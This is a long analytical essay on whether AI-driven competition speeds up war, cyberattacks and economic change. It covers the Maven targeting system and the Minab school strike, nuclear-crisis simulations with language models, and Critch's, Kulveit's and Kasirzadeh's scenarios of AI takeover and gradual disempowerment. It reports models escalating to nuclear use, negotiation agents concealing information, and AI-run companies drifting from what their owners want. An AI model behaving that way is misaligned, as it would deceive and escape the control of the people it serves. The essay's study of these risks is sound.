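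However, the US decision to sell H200s to China for a quarter of the revenue suggests that the US government does not believe it is in a race for world domination, since the chips would help its rival catch up. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) also reports that several Chinese executives played down how quickly China was catching up. On this evidence, the two countries are in an arms race over chips, but the rivalry explains only a small part of what they spend on AI.

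### Does AI leave armed forces less time to decide?

Faster targeting can push both sides to hand decisions to junior officers or to software. Suppose one army needs 30 minutes to find and destroy an enemy missile launcher after it comes out of hiding. If the enemy's commanders take 20 minutes to approve a launch, they have 10 minutes to check whether they are really under attack.

Now suppose AI lets the attacker strike within 10 minutes. The defender would lose its launchers before an order arrived, so it lets local officers fire after five minutes. The attacker then has to find launchers even faster, and may let software choose the targets. Each change is sensible for the army that makes it. But an army that once had half an hour to check whether an alarm was false now has a few minutes, and its evidence may be no better. European governments faced a similar problem with railway timetables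 in 1914.

AI can give leaders more time to decide when physics limits how fast an attack can arrive. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and AI can't make it arrive sooner. If analysts need 15 minutes to confirm a launch and AI cuts this to five, the president has 25 minutes to decide instead of 15. AI is therefore most likely to shorten the time for decisions in conflicts involving moving targets, drones and computer networks, where finding the enemy takes up much of the time.

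Armies also have a reason not to delegate jobs that machines do badly. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven, an American military AI system, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts managed 84%. In bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. A Ukrainian drone developer told the same publication that automatic targeting would hit fewer than half of the targets because the Russians camouflage them. Image recognition has probably improved since 2024, and armies will have less reason to hold back as it gets better.

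Anthropic's Claude was part of the US military's Maven system from late 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the government then barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to help with autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. This is what one would expect of a structural risk, since the work continued with other suppliers after one refused.

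### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted messages in a single display. Officers can ask it for a list of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and it suggests which unit should strike each one, with what weapons and from which direction. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Klare reports that officers previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

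With Maven's help, the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. American forces struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, said AI helped his officers "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react."

Such a pace puts great pressure on the people who check the targets. If 40 teams worked around the clock, they could spend almost ten hours on each target when there were 100 a day, but less than an hour when there were 1,000. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to make sure targets were legitimate. Albergotti (2026) raises the same worry in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, but explains that planners choose most fixed targets long before a war, so some of the checking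 can happen in advance.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while Klare puts the death toll at more than 170. The building had once been part of a military base. Central Command, which ran the American campaign, concluded in a preliminary assessment that its intelligence maps had never shown the change.

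People have explained the mistake in several ways:

- **Human error.** Albergotti's sources say that analysts had put the base on a target list compiled over decades and missed later changes. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have turned up the school. On this account, more AI might have prevented the strike.
- **A lost note.** The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but that the note never reached the targeting system, because the military's databases weren't connected.
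- **Ignored warnings.** The Pentagon's own software warned repeatedly that the intelligence was out of date, and officials ignored it for "expediency", according to three CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- **Too much trust in AI.** Klare writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Other press reports also blame over-reliance on AI.

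Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. By November, Palantir was promoting its technology as a way to protect civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them.

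These explanations are mostly compatible. The map could have been out of date because nobody saw the note, and officials could then have ignored the warning that might have saved the children. But they differ on whether speed was to blame. A slow campaign with the same map might have hit the same school. In 1999, long before Maven, American bombs killed three people at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed outdated maps and databases.

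The timing also makes Minab a weaker example of harm from speed. Planners had years to check this target, and it was one of the first they struck, so the pace of the fighting can't have forced them to skip the checks. Only the CNN account, which relies on anonymous sources, directly blames haste. If it is right, the hurry came from officials who wanted a long list of targets ready for the first day. Maven may have encouraged this by making such a long list usable, but nobody has shown that it did.

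The official inquiry could settle much of this. American investigators had concluded by March that the United States was responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). A general from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April, but members of Congress say Central Command has held on to it since (Egypt Independent). In July, lawmakers were demanding its release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A UN inquiry found in September that the strike was a war crime, according to a headline in Truthout. The Pentagon still hadn't published its findings by late November, almost nine months after the attack.

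American regulators needed less than five months to explain the Flash Crash of 2010. The delay over Minab may be due more to embarrassment than to a shortage of investigators, in which case faster investigation wouldn't help. Whatever the reason, armed forces can't learn from the report until they see it. In March, while the inquiry was under way, the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) objects that no rule requires the military to pause or order an independent audit after a strike kills many civilians. Stock exchanges have had an equivalent, the circuit breaker, for years.

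### What harm did the speed add?

Most of the suffering in Iran would have happened in a slower war too. To see what speed might add, suppose an air force plans to strike 1,000 targets, and 1% of them are mistakes. If AI lets it finish in one day instead of ten, it still makes ten mistakes. The number rises only if AI leads it to strike more targets or check them less carefully. With 3,000 targets it would make 30 mistakes, and if hurried checks also doubled the error rate to 2%, it would make 60.

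Ten mistakes may be worse if they happen in one day rather than over ten. If the air force hits a school on the first day of a slow campaign, its commanders can check the other 900 targets for the same error. In a fast campaign, the commanders will already have struck all of them. Lewis thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards, so AI will speed up mistakes people have always made.

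AI may have led the United States to strike more targets, since a slower force might not have reached 13,000 before political support ran out. But by July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list, so the number of known targets may have been the limit. In that case, AI mainly made the strikes happen sooner.

Military planners hope that a fast campaign will save lives by ending a war sooner. That hasn't happened in Iran, which was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Feldstein believes leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. One war can't show whether fast campaigns usually end wars sooner, and the American wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan dragged on without AI. The Iran war is also poor evidence about the spiral in which each army's speed makes the other delegate more to AI, because most public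 information covers only the American side.

### What happens when language models run a crisis?

Real crises between nuclear-armed states are rare, so researchers have had language models play the leaders of imaginary countries. In "Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each model play eight countries at once for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Another model worked out the consequences and described them to all the players.

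All five models that Rivera's group tested escalated to some degree, even in a scenario that began without any conflict. The countries they played often built up their armies in response to one another. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear strike.

Newer models were more sophisticated but no more peaceful. In "AI Arms and Influence" (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models could send each other messages, bluff, and choose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were much rarer. No model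 gave in, though some reduced their level of violence.

In Payne's most relevant result, GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but became much more aggressive when it knew that time was running out. This suggests that time pressure can change a model's decisions as well as its opportunities to check them. But a deadline in a game also means that nobody has to live with the consequences after the last turn, whereas generals who have only ten minutes to decide still have to live with the results.

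There are other reasons to doubt that these simulations predict real decisions. The models faced no real consequences, and they may have learned how crises go from novels and strategy books, which tend to leave out leaders who quietly back down. The designers also chose the scenario, the list of actions and the rules for winning, any of which could affect how often nuclear weapons appear. No government is known to let a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

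Comparisons with people give some idea of how far to trust the models. In "Human vs. Machine" (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional US-China crisis to more than a hundred national security experts and to language models. The models' choices resembled the experts' overall but differed on many individual actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results, so the models are poor stand-ins for particular leaders. To measure the effect of speed, researchers could give some teams of experts ten minutes for each decision and others an hour, and keep everything else the same.

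### The Chinese ship

A language model can affect a crisis without making any decisions. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship and sent up aircraft. Officials called off the operation after they found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

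One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, because the sources are anonymous and China might have responded to a boarding only with a protest. The original mistake was also an ordinary malfunction, which could have happened however fast people were working. But the report spread through the military, and people acted on it, before anyone had checked it. Because a cargo ship is slow, officials had time to find the mistake. If a chatbot had made the same mistake about a missile launcher, they might have had only minutes.

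## Could faster competition alone lead to a catastrophe?

The false report about the Chinese ship ended harmlessly, but a similar mistake in a faster crisis could start a war. Some researchers think that competition involving AI could even end civilisation, or leave people permanently unable to influence it, without anybody wanting either result. Andrew Critch, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and a group led by Jan Kulveit have each described a way for this to happen, but each depends on something besides speed.

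### Wars that start automatically

In 2021 the AI researcher Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is to blame. In the shortest, the "flash war", two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. One of the systems malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, and the resulting war kills everyone.

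Critch tells two versions of this story. In one, the computers launch the weapons. In the other, people launch them, but they have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack, so the result is the same. Requiring a person to launch the weapons doesn't help much if that person has no other information and isn't allowed to wait.

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to continue no matter which people or machines carry out its steps. He compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times. It may be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else. Similarly, fixing one country's warning system might do less good than ending the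 policy of answering threats with threats.

Critch points out that such processes can arise at any speed. A slow war could also kill everyone, for example if two sides kept building robots to hunt each other's citizens. But a slow war gives people more chances to make peace, so Critch thinks a fast one might be more likely to end in extinction.

Suppose two countries' warning systems each produce a convincing false alarm once every ten years. If officers have half an hour to check and catch 99% of the false alarms, they will start a war by mistake about once in 500 years. If they have five minutes and catch only 80%, they will start one about once in 25 years. Better AI could also make false alarms rarer, but in this example they would have to be twenty times rarer to offset the lost time.

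Besides speed, the flash war scenario requires two countries that rely on immediate retaliation, a convincing malfunction, and leaders who can't check the alarm or call off the response. These assumptions are plausible. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. The scenario's last assumption, that the weapons kill everyone, is much harder to defend. A large nuclear war could kill billions of people, many through famine, but some would probably survive.

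### Companies that no longer need people

In Critch's longer story, the "production web", companies start to use AI that can do most of a manager's job. Those that keep human managers make decisions more slowly and lose business, so nearly all companies automate. The automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they can negotiate faster. Eventually they include mines, builders, power companies and robot factories, and can supply everything they need without human workers.

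At first, people benefit. Goods are cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. It is hard to sue the companies or break them up, because antitrust law is based on harm to consumers, who are benefiting from the low prices. By the time people realise that the companies aren't acting in humanity's interests, society depends on them too much to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

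Critch changes the details to show that they don't matter much. In another version the companies replace engineers before managers. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but a few countries relax their rules to attract business. Their economies boom, and the stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. In the fastest version, automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency begin covering the Earth with factories in about a year.

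The production web makes several assumptions besides faster competition:

- AI and robots can do every job that the economy needs, including building and repairing more robots.
- Companies keep gaining an advantage by removing people from their decisions.
- The companies stop acting in the interests of the people who own them.
- Governments notice the danger too late or can't agree on what to do.

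### Would the companies still serve their owners?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, questioned the third of these assumptions in the comments below Critch's post. He considered an AI chief executive that really does what the shareholders want. He argued that it might automate the whole company, trade very fast and grow as quickly as possible, but would still give the shareholders the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, the AI would put as much effort into getting them for the shareholders as it had into building factories. Christiano asked Critch at which decision such a company would begin to harm its owners.

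Critch answered with a story about a company run by an AI chief executive. At first the AI consults the board often, and its decisions stay close to what the board wants. But board meetings slow the company down and its rivals have stopped holding them, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting it. The AI may warn that it will then make more decisions the board would dislike. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law might forbid one. Each company drifts further from what its owners want, even though its AI is following instructions.

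Christiano replied that an AI that keeps a board happy while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment, in which an AI pursues the wrong goals. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree because small errors can build up. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted, and nobody corrected the errors, only 37% would remain.

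They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to keep serving people. Christiano thought it would cost very little. Suppose most companies reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and gives the rest to people. If companies' growth rates are proportional to the share of income they reinvest, by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, the generous company's share has fallen by only about a third. (Christiano's rough figure was a half.) Taxes and wars typically move far more wealth than that.

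The answer is very different if serving people also makes a company slow. If waiting for human approval halved the company's growth rate, it would grow only 100-fold while the economy grew 10,000-fold, and its share of the economy would fall by 99%. This is the strongest reason to think that speed matters in the production web. But owners can benefit from a company without approving every decision, since most shareholders today approve almost none and still receive dividends.

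Carl Shulman, who co-wrote "Racing to the Precipice", doubted that governments would stand by. A few countries control most of the world's economy and nearly all of its military power, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much smaller threats than extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman thought this would motivate governments more than climate change does, because the leaders would be saving themselves. Critch still put the chance of extinction through such a race to the bottom at 10% or more this century, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single AI or group.

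The production web seems to depend on misaligned AI. Critch's post describes the companies' real objectives as "large and opaque networks of parameters", and in the discussion Critch accepted the word "misaligned" for them. Competition explains why the owners might tolerate such AI. But if companies could cheaply build AI that did what its owners wanted, faster competition alone probably wouldn't kill the owners.

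### When institutions no longer depend on people

Even if Christiano is right about shareholders, many people own no shares and depend on their wages and their governments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve ordinary people largely because they need those people, and that competition could remove this need. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps rather than a sudden takeover.

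About 60% of US national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI can do almost any job better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human workers will lose to one that replaces them with AI. People then have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

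A rough example shows how much would then depend on governments. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. AI makes the economy ten times larger, but workers receive 1% of it, or 10 units. If the government taxes the other 990 units at 10% and gives the money to the workers, they have 109 units and are richer, although their share of the economy has fallen from 60% to 11%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Without the tax, the workers have a sixth of what they started with. If companies also bid up the price of land and energy, workers may be unable to afford food, which would be absolute disempowerment.

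But a government might have less reason to collect that tax. Governments now rely on their citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and run the administration, and soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that gets its money from AI companies and its security from machines could ignore protests with less risk. Political scientists have seen something similar in "rentier states", which are funded mainly by oil or other income from abroad and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Competition between countries adds pressure to automate these jobs, since a country that kept people in them might fall behind one that didn't.

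The same could happen to culture. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them have tended to die out, because they needed living people to spread them. That limit would disappear if AI systems could write, share and consume most of the world's stories and arguments. AI could also test new versions of an ideology faster than people could learn to resist the harmful ones. This uneven acceleration is the part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument in which speed itself does the most harm.

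Economies, governments and cultures sometimes correct one another's failings, but Kulveit and colleagues don't think we can count on this. Rich companies can lobby governments and advertise to voters. Even a successful remedy may move the problem elsewhere. If the state replaces lost wages with a payment to everyone, for example, people become more dependent on a state that needs them less.

This account requires AI that can replace people in nearly every important job, not just help them work faster. It also requires that votes, property and legal rights fail to protect people once nobody needs their work, that countries lose out if they hold back, and that the loss of influence is permanent. The AI doesn't have to disobey its owners, and none of this has to happen quickly. A slower race would give people more time to notice, but the outcome would be the same if they did nothing.

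The evidence on whether legal rights would hold is mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has stayed one. Retired people don't work or serve in armies, but governments spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. However, the Norwegian government still needs Norwegian workers and soldiers, and most pensioners have working relatives. No country has yet had to decide how to treat its citizens when it needed almost none of them.

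Owning property may not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, even though they started with most of the wealth. But the landowners didn't starve, and many of their families stayed rich for generations, so their history is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

People could begin to lose influence before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI. If the people on those teams let AI shape the values in their work, and the teams still win because they are more efficient, important work could gradually reflect less of what people want. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes this from the more permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

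### Many small failures and one large shock

Debates about catastrophe from AI have mostly concerned a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" alternative, in which many smaller harms, none of them a threat to civilisation on its own, could gradually weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse.

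Kasirzadeh's hypothetical scenario is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people don't trust their governments enough to cooperate. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

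In a simple model of how this could happen, a perfectly healthy society has a score of 100. Each year new problems remove 3 points, and repairs restore a tenth of the missing points. The score settles at 70, where the losses and the repairs are equal. A 50-point shock then leaves the society at 20, and it can recover. If AI doubles the problems to 6 points a year but repairs don't improve, the score settles at 40, and the same shock takes it below zero. If repairs also become twice as fast, the score stays at 70.

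For the accumulative account to hold, the harms must therefore weaken the same institutions and grow faster than society can repair them. A society can probably cope with either unreliable news or an unstable stock market, but it may struggle with both if it needs trusted news to calm the market. There must also be a large enough shock, and the collapse must be permanent. The shock in Kasirzadeh's example is a deliberate attack, and in her imagined 2040 people also misuse AI to engineer biological weapons. Her scenario thus involves malice as well as competition, although an accident could replace the attack.

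The hardest part to establish is that the damage would be permanent. Earlier civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and mentions how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread around the world, but it doesn't show that a connected world is less able to recover. Most economies recovered within a few years, helped by vaccines that depended on international research and trade.

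### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh leave out politics, and that all the feedback in their scenarios makes the danger worse. In real societies, people who dislike a change may strike, sue, vote for someone else or break the machines. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did.

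Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while the Chinese government can control both its companies and the public debate. A smooth worldwide slide into powerlessness therefore seems unlikely. People might even react before the most powerful AI exists, because they expect it. Jedlička calls a large enough reaction a "social singularity". A prediction of disaster could then prove false because people believed it and acted in time.

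These are good reasons to doubt any single forecast, but the criticism is slightly overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but argue that AI surveillance and automated police could make protest much less effective, and that countries that give up AI's benefits to protect human influence may lose power to those that don't. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots, and she allows for partial recoveries.

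The history doesn't all support Jedlička either. The Luddites resisted, but the British government sent in troops and textile mills went on mechanising. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the system it was meant to overthrow. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden upheaval, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment. The conflict he expects could itself be disastrous if it became a war between nuclear-armed countries.

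### How well the evidence supports each outcome

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the failure-mode analysis from October 2026, treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as different outcomes that need separate evidence. A disaster can kill a great many people without being permanent, and people could lose control of their future while staying healthy and prosperous. The analysis writes the total chance of a permanent loss as

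P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe),

where Q is the chance of avoiding every kind of permanent loss after a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe involving AI is 10%, and humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding permanent loss if one happens. The first part is then only 0.5%. If gradual disempowerment adds another 1%, the total is 1.5%, and two thirds of it comes from a process with no disaster in it. These figures are invented, and the analysis offers no estimates of its own. But they show why evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster isn't enough to show that it could end humanity's future.

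The best-supported possibility is that AI makes other disasters more likely. Shared software could cause several power or communication networks to fail together. Automated hacking could leave defenders less time to respond, and military AI could leave generals less time. Competition rarely causes such a disaster directly, but it can lead people to test less, connect AI to more equipment and accept smaller safety margins. The flash crash of 2010 and the Chinese ship show parts of this happening on a small scale.

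Even a small increase in danger could matter a great deal. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year and AI raises it to 1.25%. Nobody would notice the difference in any one year, but the chance of a war within thirty years would rise from 26% to 31%.

AI could also make some disasters less likely, because it helps people find software flaws, monitor power grids and develop vaccines. For biological weapons, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends comparing people who use AI with similar people who rely on ordinary sources. It also warns that a good answer to a written question doesn't show that someone could do the work in a laboratory. The evidence that competition can increase these dangers is fairly good, but nobody has measured AI's net effect on all of them together.

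The claim that competition could cause a lasting loss of human control has much weaker support. The argument is coherent, and oil states show how a government can become less responsive to its citizens when it needs them less. AI's rapid progress has also made it easier to believe that machines could replace people in most jobs. But employment and wages were still rising in 2026, and people can still vote, strike and switch off most of the AI they use. Disempowerment is also hard to define. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines it, and warns that people might not detect the change until they had already given up their authority.

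To detect early signs, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the economy goes to AI instead of to workers or owners, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. A steady change in all of these would strengthen their case, especially if elections and consumers' choices began to have less effect, but it wouldn't prove that the loss was permanent.

Extinction is the least well-supported outcome. People live in many places, and some depend very little on modern industry, so a collapse that destroyed most cities would still leave survivors. The companies in Critch's scenario would have to keep expanding until they had ruined the land, water and air everywhere, which would take far more industry than exists today. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction because people need a lot of land and energy to live.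 But they don't show why nobody, including the owners of the AI, would set aside enough for even a small population.

Some experts nevertheless think extinction is likely. Kulveit and colleagues report that by 2024 Critch put the chance at 50% that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result, with the last people most likely dying between 2040 and 2050. This estimate is a personal judgement that depends on all the assumptions behind the production web. If there were five such assumptions and each had an 87% chance of being true given the ones before it, the overall chance would be about 50%. At 60% each, it would be about 8%.

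## Can agreements, rules and defences keep up?

How far this damage goes depends on whether the people who limit it are speeding up too. Cybersecurity is a good test because AI helps both attackers and defenders, and researchers count what both sides do. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals much. That forecast is close to what Schmachtenberger means by an accelerant.

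### The attacks of autumn 2026

The clearest figures come from Japan, where companies must report a personal data leak within three to five days of discovering it. The privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The daily average therefore rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in early October.

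The true number of leaks could be higher, because the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms. But a single break-in at a cloud company can lead many of its customers to file reports, so the number of attacks may have grown less than the number of reports. *Double Trouble* links many of the breaches to AI tools but doesn't give a figure.

Other countries also reported a rise at about the same time. On 24 November Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had been hitting governments, police forces and other organisations around the world since at least October. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks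 targeting U.S. government*). These statements are vaguer than the Japanese figures, but together they make a coincidence unlikely.

### Faster discovery, slower repairs

AI has also helped defenders find software flaws before attackers do. Monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google researchers quoted in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

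But a software fix protects users only once they install it. The credit-rating company Moody's found that half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using were still unpatched after 87 days, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*. The security company VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. By these figures, a typical organisation used to install the fix about a month before the first known attack and now installs it about a week after. The comparison is rough, since the two companies studied different flaws and Moody's used data from February.

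Discovering more software flaws can make an organisation less safe for a while. If it learns of 10 flaws a week and takes 12 weeks to fix each one, it has about 120 open flaws at any time. If AI doubles the number discovered each week and repairs take as long as before, the organisation has about 240. To get back to 120, it must halve the repair time, which is difficult for a hospital or bank that has to test each update before trusting it.

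Attackers can also learn from announcements of software flaws. In early 2026, security researchers used an AI agent to find a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its announcement, and five more groups were using it within a week. Developers often keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) passes on other programmers' warning that AI may have made this practice too slow.

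Still, most of the flaws that AI finds have not led to an attack. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication held steady while disclosures grew. VulnCheck's researcher concluded that AI was helping defenders more (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). These findings date from July, before the autumn rise. Google later counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

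The NCSC is fairly optimistic about the long run. None of the weaknesses it saw attackers use in the autumn was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. In its annual report, the NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own their systems and can change them. But David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more at first, because automated defences aren't reliable enough yet. The British government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks.

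Automated defences also make mistakes, so it matters which decisions people hand over to them. The FBI wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically but have a person approve payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). This division is sensible because a technician can reconnect a computer that the software cut off by mistake, but money sent to a thief usually can't be recovered.

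### Proofs instead of patches

A different kind of defence could remove some flaws from the contest between attackers and defenders. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries, ready-made code that programmers build into their own software. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, a small operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify.

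Testers run a program on many inputs to see whether it fails. If one input in a trillion makes it crash, a billion random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A proof shows by logic that no input of a given kind can cause the crash, and a separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Most defences only make an attack harder, and attackers can respond with more effort, but extra effort gains them nothing if the proof is right and covers the real system.

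The Claude proofs fall far short of guaranteeing security. They apply only to 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the code won't crash or misuse memory, but a program that does neither can still show private records to the wrong person. They would also have done little against the autumn's attacks, which exploited familiar weaknesses that organisations had not fixed.

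### Could AI help rivals agree?

Unlike a defence, which helps whoever installs it, an agreement can remove the reason for a contest. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested an AI mediator in "AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation" (2024). People in Britain wrote their opinions on divisive political questions. A language model drafted a statement that a whole group might support, then revised it in response to the members' criticism. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the participants had little at stake and did not have to keep any promises.

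Negotiators can use similar tools to get more for themselves. "Advancing AI Negotiations" (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, including how often they reached a deal. But dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the gains, and some agents concealed information.

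AI that can work out a negotiator's private limit could put people off negotiating. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $100 and a seller will accept $60, so any price in between helps both. If the seller's AI works out the buyer's limit from the way the buyer writes, it can hold out for $99, which gives the seller $39 of the $40 gain. This buyer still gains $1, but the next one may refuse to talk. Governments have even more to hide, so they might accept an AI mediator only if neither side controlled it.

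AI may be more useful for checking whether rivals keep an agreement. A worldwide network of sensors monitors compliance with the nuclear test ban, and its software must distinguish explosions from earthquakes and noise. Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth reported in "NET-VISA" (2013) that their statistical program missed around 60% fewer events than the software then in use. The program is much older than today's AI, but it gives treaty members better evidence, which is more likely to help rivals cooperate than a quicker reaction to a doubtful signal.

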